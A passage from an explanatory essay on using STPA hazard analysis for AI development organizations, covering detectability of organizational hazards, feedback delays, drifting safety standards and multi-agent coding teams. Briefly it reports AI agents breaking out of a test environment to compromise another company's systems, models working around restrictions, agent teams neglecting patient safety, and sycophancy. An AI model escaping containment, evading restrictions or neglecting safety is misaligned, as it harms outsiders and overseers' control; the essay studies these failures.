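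Mylius gives a good reason to expect language models to work for STPA. The method divides the analysis into small, defined tasks, and a person can trace each result back to the previous step. A language model can draft answers for every control action in minutes, whereas a person may get bored near the end. But Mylius also cites a 2025 paper by Graydon and Lehman, who studied the use of language models for safety arguments and recommend treating the practice as experimental until research shows it is valid.

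Such research has to measure two kinds of error, one much easier to measure than the other. Suppose a system has 40 unsafe control actions that matter, and a language model proposes 100, including 30 of those 40.

| | Number | How a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | 30 | By reading the list |
| Useless entries | 70 | By reading the list |
| Missing entries | 10 | Only by comparison with another source |

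An expert who reads the output can tell that 70 per cent of it is useless. The useless part wastes time but does no other harm. The 25 per cent of real problems that the output misses are more dangerous, and the expert will find them only by redoing part of the analysis. A fair trial would therefore compare the output with the work of experts who had not seen it.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a different source of risk, the software around the language model. It applies STPA to a tool for hazard analysis and finds several ways the tool could fail. For example, it might not log a call to the model, might change its guiding rules between runs, or might email a report that still contains validation errors. Someone could also tamper with the description of the system to steer the analysis. Developers should prevent all of these problems, but even a tool that logs everything correctly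 can miss the most important hazard.

Better models alone will not remove another limit. A language model that works from design documents will draw the feedback they describe, but the hazard may be that nobody reads the reports carrying that feedback. Snover says that when Google's analysts asked teams what their system was for, the teams were often silent. The analysts learned something from that silence, whereas a language model might have supplied a plausible goal. A model could also interview the staff, but they would need the same promise of anonymity that Leveson and Thomas gave their interviewees.

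### Would another team find the same hazards?

Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA required much less time and money than the traditional methods it was compared with. This claim and the one by Hong, Timperley and Kästner seem to conflict because they have different baselines. An aircraft maker that already does thorough hazard analyses may save money by switching to STPA. A machine learning team that now spends an afternoon brainstorming will need more time for it, since even the narrow analyses of text-to-image models took 10 to 12 hours each.

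The claim that STPA finds more is also hard to interpret when it comes from the method's creators and when, as in the aerospace case, a template can generate entries. Researchers could learn more by giving the same system to two teams that do not communicate. The overlap between their lists would show how much depends on the analysts, and it would also allow a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by catching and marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the teams find *a* and *b* hazards, and *c* of these appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

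total = *a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15. If 10 hazards are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different hazards between them, so about five are missing. If only five are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, and about half of the hazards are on neither list.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Both teams will list the obvious hazards, and teams using the same handbook will tend to overlook the same things, so the number of missed hazards is probably higher than the estimate. A large estimate would still be a clear warning, and a student trial such as the one for PHASE could supply the two lists.

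It is harder to test whether the lists predict later incidents, because people use a useful list to prevent them. Google's engineers corrected the flaw in the road closure program, so no one will see whether the accident they predicted would have happened. A company could date each list, store it where nobody can edit it, and later check the hazards that managers decided not to address. If those hazards lead to incidents more often than ordinary faults in similar systems do, the analysts have shown some foresight. The entries would have to be specific enough to turn out false, like the prediction that a closure will stay off the map after one failed update.

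Mylius suggests a more modest trial for AI companies. One or two people would analyse a single threat, compare their scenarios with the hazards the company had already identified, and record the cost. This would show whether STPA had added anything, but not whether the new hazards were real. Mylius also defends relying on expert judgement, since there is little data on rare and severe AI accidents from which to calculate probabilities. That is a fair reply to people who want numbers, but it gives no reason to trust one expert's list over another's, which is why comparing teams matters.

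### The incentive to draw a harmless diagram

Google's results also come from a field in which missed hazards hurt the company itself. The losses in the road closure analysis were reduced user trust, failure of the product's mission and bad publicity, so Google's engineers had a strong reason to find the hazards. A company may have less reason to look when its model harms someone outside the company, such as a person whom the police wrongly arrest, because the company may suffer little itself and the analysis could delay a launch.

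The people who draw the diagram usually work for people who should appear in it, and they can avoid trouble without writing anything false. They might draw the boundary around the model and its operators, leave out the executive who sets growth targets, or combine several teams into one box labelled "development". Each choice is defensible because every diagram has to simplify. In the GPT-4o case, a single box for "release process" would have hidden that expert testers had doubts and that the decision-makers overruled them.

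Legal worries can also discourage companies from recording hazards. Rismani and colleagues point out that responsibility for a harm often depends on whether someone could have foreseen it, and a hazard list is written proof that someone did. One programme manager they interviewed described teams that had to decide for themselves what was fair enough and worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" A company that records a hazard and leaves it in place may be worse off in court than one that never looked for hazards. Regulators could reverse this incentive by requiring the analysis, so that a missing or evasive list would count against the company.

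This argument is about incentives, and the aerospace case shows that analysts sometimes resist them. Still, a reader can check such a diagram against facts that are hard to manipulate, such as who signed the last release approval and who set the testing budget. If those people are missing from the diagram, the reader can ask the analysts why.

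## Which hazards exist only between teams

Even if analysts draw an accurate diagram of an organization, they might have found the same hazards for less money by testing the model. Supporters of organizational analysis tend to conflate the claim that a hazard originates in the organization with the claim that people can detect it only by looking there. The GPT-4o update supports only the first claim, since a sycophancy test would probably have caught the fault.

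The claim about origins is almost too easy to support, because people build every model and an analyst can trace nearly any fault to something somebody did or failed to do. The claim about detection matters more to a company deciding whether to pay for an STPA or for more tests.

### A test of detectability

People can detect a hazard only by looking at the organization if it meets three conditions:

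1. Every component meets its own specification.
2. No model-level evaluation would show the problem.
3. Changing the model alone would not remove the problem.

A component here can be a program or a single team's task. The analyst has to apply the conditions to the dangerous state, not to its cause. "The team lacks feedback" is a cause, and it would meet the conditions automatically because no evaluation of a model can detect it, so the result would prove nothing. The analyst should ask whether a test would reveal the danger that the missing feedback leads to.

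The railway with the crack detector can supply a case that passes. Suppose the model finds a crack at two in the morning and sends an alert. The firm that trained the model assumes that the railway's night staff read alerts as they arrive, while the railway assumes that the firm telephones about urgent ones. Neither happens, so the first train crosses the crack at full speed. The model found the crack, the software delivered the alert, and the office closes any line it knows is cracked. The model would get full marks on stored photographs, and a more accurate one wouldn't help, because any extra alerts would go to the same unread inbox.

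Other patterns from the published cases do less well:

| Pattern and example | Components meet their specifications? | Hidden from model tests? | Remains if only the model changes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams each assume that the other checks (the unread alert) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Late requirements (filters for text-to-image data) | Yes | No, harmful images appear | Not in this model, though the next dataset may bring it back | Fails |
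| No feedback from data users to data makers (hairline cracks) | Yes | Only if the test labels share the fault | Yes, if the new model learns from the same labels | Passes in part |
| Overruled warning (GPT-4o) | No, the model broke OpenAI's own rule | No | No | Fails |
| Proxy target (opioid risk scores) | Yes | In part | In part | Passes in part |
| Release standards that loosen under deadlines | Yes, because the standard moved | No | Not in this model, though the next one faces the looser standard | Fails |

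The table counts any test that somebody could have designed, including tests people would think of only after an accident. If it counted only tests a team would have thought of beforehand, more rows would qualify, but so would every ordinary bug that nobody had thought to test for.

Rismani and colleagues use the late requirement as an example to argue that an analysis focused on the model can overlook problems inside a company. They are right about the delay, but people who evaluate image models already look for the harmful images it can cause.

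Missing feedback from data users is harder to classify. In their later paper, Rismani and colleagues report it as a common cause across their cases, because people who develop a model often use data that another group collected at another time. Whether a test exposes the resulting fault depends on the test data. In the railway example, photographs labelled from an ultrasonic inspection would expose it. The missing feedback mainly explains why nobody had such photographs.

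The care-programme algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs and underestimated the needs of Black patients. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the algorithm's developers had worried about bias but did not see that their proxy concealed it. Comparing the scores with patients' actual health would show the problem, and a better target would largely correct it. Researchers could also compare the opioid scores with overdoses and retrain that model, but neither step would stop a warning letter from pushing a doctor to drop a seriously ill patient.

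### Other ways to find what model tests miss

Model tests cannot find a hazard that meets all three conditions, but practical exercises can, as can STPA. For example, the railway could send a false alert at two in the morning and see whether anyone closed the line. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends several exercises of this kind. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the likely reasons, which lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. In chaos engineering, operators deliberately cause failures in a running system to see how well it recovers.

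A drill tests only the situation that somebody chose to rehearse, whereas in STPA an analyst examines every control action in turn. But a drill shows what people do in practice, which can differ from the diagram. For example, the diagram might have an arrow from the alert system to the night staff even though nobody on the night shift has the password.

Some hazards arise outside the model but not between teams. Rismani and colleagues write that the sepsis model could perform acceptably in an audit of the model alone, yet a doctor could still misdiagnose an infant after trusting or misreading an alarm. This hazard arises between a program and its user, so researchers could study it by giving the alarm to doctors in a simulated ward, without knowing anything about the teams that built it. The harm from Netflix's release of viewing records also arose outside the model, but one company's decision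 to publish the data was enough to cause it.

### Two checkers and no check

Adding a second checker does not always make a process safer, though managers often do it for that reason. Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, a thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT, explains that engineers duplicate machine parts on the assumption that the parts will fail independently, but people who know about each other do not behave independently.

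Her example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The assistant bosun and the first officer were both responsible for making sure the doors were closed, but the same circumstances kept both of them away. Each may have assumed that the other would do it.

Some invented numbers show how a second checker can make matters worse. Suppose one reviewer with sole responsibility for a dataset catches 90 of every 100 faults. The company adds another reviewer, both relax, and each now catches 60. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is:

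0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

Together the reviewers catch 84 faults, fewer than the single reviewer did. If they skip the same difficult items, they may catch as few as 60. Stringfellow is especially wary of checks that require only a tick on a form, because the checker can skip the work while everyone else still feels safer.

Responsibilities can have gaps as well as overlaps. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered wrong constants in its software. Stringfellow reports that nobody was responsible for testing the software once it was on the rocket. A guidance engineer noticed odd readings, but the message did not reach the managers who could have acted on it in time. This accident fails the test above because the software itself was wrong. The organization contributed by not assigning anyone to check the loaded software, a step that could have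 exposed the error.

### AI agents that leave safety to each other

AI agents now do much of the programming for machine learning systems, sometimes in teams, and they can fail in a similar way. Researchers can also use them to repeat an organizational failure dozens of times under the same conditions, which they can't do with a company.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least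 27. Even without a single false alarm, the average cost would be:

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. In a group with 28 sepsis patients, the teams' programs would miss 16 or 17 more.

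To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours. They call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present.

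Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped on three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap, and neither did having coders review each other's work. These results support Stringfellow's point about overlapping responsibility, at least for agents.

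The study partly meets the conditions for detectability. Tests of a single agent would not have predicted how a team would behave. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, when the task was to build a news recommender. Switching models would not have reliably fixed the problem either. Teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only about 1 point on the sepsis task but between 12 and 17 on the recommender. However, anyone who tested the finished sepsis program would have seen at once that it missed patients. The researchers measured the gap with such tests.

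A few features of the study limit how far its results apply to other teams. The coders in the basic team could not message each other, a restriction few human teams would accept, and every agent was a Claude model. Diffusion of responsibility explained the recommender results much less well. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, so it may have found more neglect in the runs that ended badly, although it had to quote evidence.

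Encouraging agents to take the initiative also carries a risk, since models in the incidents at Anthropic caused trouble by working around restrictions. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, because an agent that takes the initiative can do harm too. Giving one agent explicit authority over safety avoids having to encourage initiative in all nine agents.

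### Feedback that takes eight weeks

A team can receive the right feedback and still get it too late. Suppose users' complaints about a chatbot take eight weeks to reach the people who train it, because support staff have to sort them and an analyst has to write a report for a monthly meeting. The training team releases a new version every week. The number of further releases it makes before it hears about a fault is roughly:

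delay / time between releases = 8 weeks / 1 week = 8

If later versions build on the faulty one, the team can't simply withdraw it. Confirming that a correction worked takes another eight weeks, so the team may have made 16 releases before it knows that users have stopped complaining.

The delay can also lead the team to overcorrect. When the first complaints arrive, the team makes a filter slightly stricter. The following week's complaints are still about the old version, so the team tightens the filter again. By the time it hears from users of the first corrected version, it has made about eight corrections, when one might have been enough. A dosing algorithm overcorrects in the same way if it adds insulin before the last dose has taken effect.

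Delays of this length are realistic. Anthropic took at least 62 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A team running a round of tests every week would have completed eight more rounds in that time.

An ordinary control structure would not show the delay, since an arrow looks the same whether the message takes an hour or two months. Analysts can correct this by writing the usual delay beside each feedback arrow and comparing it with the time between releases. Model tests can also shorten the delay. If evaluators can reproduce a fault in an afternoon, the team does not have to wait for complaints about it, so the delay is most dangerous for faults that nobody has written a test for.

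### Lessons from Challenger and the 737 MAX

*Unsafe at any AUC* draws six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters and finds a counterpart to each in AI:

| Lesson | Disasters | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations underestimate risk | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives override safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
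| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Companies ship trial versions that others come to depend on |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Managers sideline research on harms |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and on certifying the model |
| Responsibility moves down to operators | Uber's test car, Air France 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

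The behaviour in the right-hand column is recognizable, but the paper does not measure how common any of it is. The two best-known disasters are also better evidence of where hazards come from than of where people can detect them.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals in its booster rockets had failed in the cold. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the night before, engineers from Morton Thiokol, the contractor, had argued against launching because cold weather was forecast. Engineers had documented damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

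Testing the seals at low temperature could reveal the danger, and some engineers already knew about it. *Challenger* therefore fails the detectability test for the same reason as the GPT-4o update. Studying the organization explains why a known danger did not stop the launch.

By contrast, changing one component would have made the two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, much less likely. A program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and making the program compare two sensors would have removed that weakness. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing had argued that the system's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe, although the MAX version differed in important ways. A company building an AI product makes the same inference when it relies on a general-purpose model's record in a different product.

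The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank is closer to what happens in an AI company. The bank's risk department ran a stress test, which showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank. Although the test had worked, the department changed the assumptions in its risk model because it did not like the result. About two and a half years later, rates rose and the bank collapsed. Evaluators who adjust the scoring after a model fails do much the same as the risk department did.

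Companies sometimes respond to such cases by appointing an official critic. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw the objections as a formality. It argues that a critic's influence depends on whether the organization has agreed beforehand to treat a certain kind of objection as decisive. OpenAI's testers could object in April 2025, but the decision-makers were free to weigh the objection against user ratings.

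The shuttle analogy has limits. Barkett and colleagues point out that engineers can inspect a seal and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal variation. Some AI mistakes are also easier to correct, because a company can withdraw a chatbot update within a day or so, while NASA could not recall a shuttle after launch. This does not apply to the mistakes of an agent that has already acted on someone else's systems.

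### Standards that loosen a little at a time

Dobbe repeats Leveson's lesson that systems tend to move towards higher risk. The idea goes back to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that safeguards are likely to degenerate when pressure to cut costs dominates. Both regard this movement as predictable, so people can watch for early signs of it.

Suppose a company's first model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of test prompts. At every deadline, managers accept a rate up to 10 per cent higher than the last one, because so small a difference hardly seems worth a delay. If each model uses the full allowance, the rate after eight more releases is:

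1 per cent × 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 per cent

The rate has doubled, although every model met the standard in force at the time. This pattern fails the detectability test because any evaluator can measure the 2.1 per cent. But the evaluator also needs the original limit to see that the company would once have rejected the model.

Old and new results are hard to compare. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (2026) notes that Rasmussen's picture specifies neither units nor a measurable boundary. In software, replacing a component can also change what a counter measures. Similarly, when developers replace a set of test prompts, 1 per cent on the new set may be better or worse than 1 per cent on the old one. A company that wants to detect drift therefore has to keep running some of its old tests.

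Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind such drift. Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto the people who urge caution. Past success looks like evidence of safety. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them, and outside overseers gradually lose their independence. They argue that all four mechanisms are at work in AI companies.

The paper's evidence for this is suggestive at best. All three organizations it examines had well-documented disasters, so the cases cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. The paper also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems. The incident was serious, but it does not by itself show that earlier successes had made anyone careless. The paper concedes that revised safety policies and the departures of safety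 researchers are consistent with both drift and learning by the companies.

They do propose a way to tell learning from drifting standards. A company that is learning would change its policies after new safety information, while one whose standards are drifting would change them after competitive events such as a rival's launch. This would be worth trying, since many of the policies and their revisions are public. But a rival's launch can also bring new safety information, for instance by showing that a feared ability does little harm in practice, so researchers would have to examine the reasons for a change as well as its date.

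*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that competition affects safety. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's last move. A game cannot show how a company with lawyers, customers and a safety team will behave, but this one suggests that falling behind is an early sign that a company may develop less safely.

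One remedy is to set the standard before the deadline arrives. Software companies do this for reliability with an "error budget". If a service may be unavailable for 0.1 per cent of a 30-day month, the budget is about 43 minutes. Engineers who have used it up stop launching new features. *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that leaders can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. This works partly because outages hurt the company itself. When the harm falls on outsiders, the paper predicts that regulators or others will have to impose the commitment.

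### What an arrow leaves out

Control structures describe some relations between people poorly. Rismani and colleagues concede that the language of control and feedback misses much of how people make decisions together and influence each other. A release meeting shows why this matters. Suppose three teams have to choose among three options:

| Team | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
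| Safety | Delay the release | Release to a few users | Release to everyone with a filter |
| Product | Release to a few users | Release to everyone with a filter | Delay the release |
| Sales | Release to everyone with a filter | Delay the release | Release to a few users |

If the teams vote on two options at a time, a delay beats a release to a few users, a release to a few users beats a release to everyone, and a release to everyone beats a delay, each by two votes to one. The option introduced last therefore wins, so the person who sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. An analyst who drew an arrow from each team to the release could easily leave that person out, because chairing a meeting carries no formal authority over the product.

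Voting puzzles of this kind belong to social choice theory, the study of how groups combine conflicting preferences. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to all of machine learning development, from whether to build a system to the choice of data, labels and training objectives. Their framework describes shared decisions more precisely than a hierarchy of controllers can. But they study how such decisions could reflect the wishes of everyone affected, and do not look for hazards. An analyst could ask, as they do, whose preferences count at each stage, and then use STPA to identify what might go wrong.

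Stringfellow warns that managers who control budgets and staffing can use their influence to erode safety decisions that formally belong to someone else. An analyst can draw a budget as a control action, but deference is harder to show in a diagram. She describes an airline in the 1990s whose younger pilots raised safety concerns so politely that older captains could miss them, until training changed how crews spoke to each other. A diagram of that cockpit would have included the right feedback arrow even before the training.

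Another objection is that every new control makes the organization more complicated. Adding a sixth team to five raises the number of pairs that may need to coordinate from 10 to 15. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. If he is right, an extra reviewer or approval step may create new ways to fail. Srinivasan and colleagues found some support for this in one version of their experiment, where giving each of the eight coders its own reviewer agent did not reliably make the result safer.

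*Unsafe at any AUC* reports Leveson's reply that added controls help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and check them against it. Controls that people add piecemeal after each incident gradually stop matching the system they are supposed to protect. A redesign that eliminates the hazard is best, because it can reduce both risk and complexity. Anthropic's decision to disconnect its internal evaluations from the internet comes close to this because it removes a path to outsiders instead of adding another person to watch that path.

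The reply is partly persuasive, and the safety lead in the agent experiment fits it better than the eight reviewers do. But it depends on the model of the system being accurate and staying accurate. Companies reorganize their teams, change contractors and hand work to AI agents, often without telling whoever drew the diagram. Unless someone updates it each time, the controls engineers derived from it will eventually fit the organization as poorly as the bolted-on ones.
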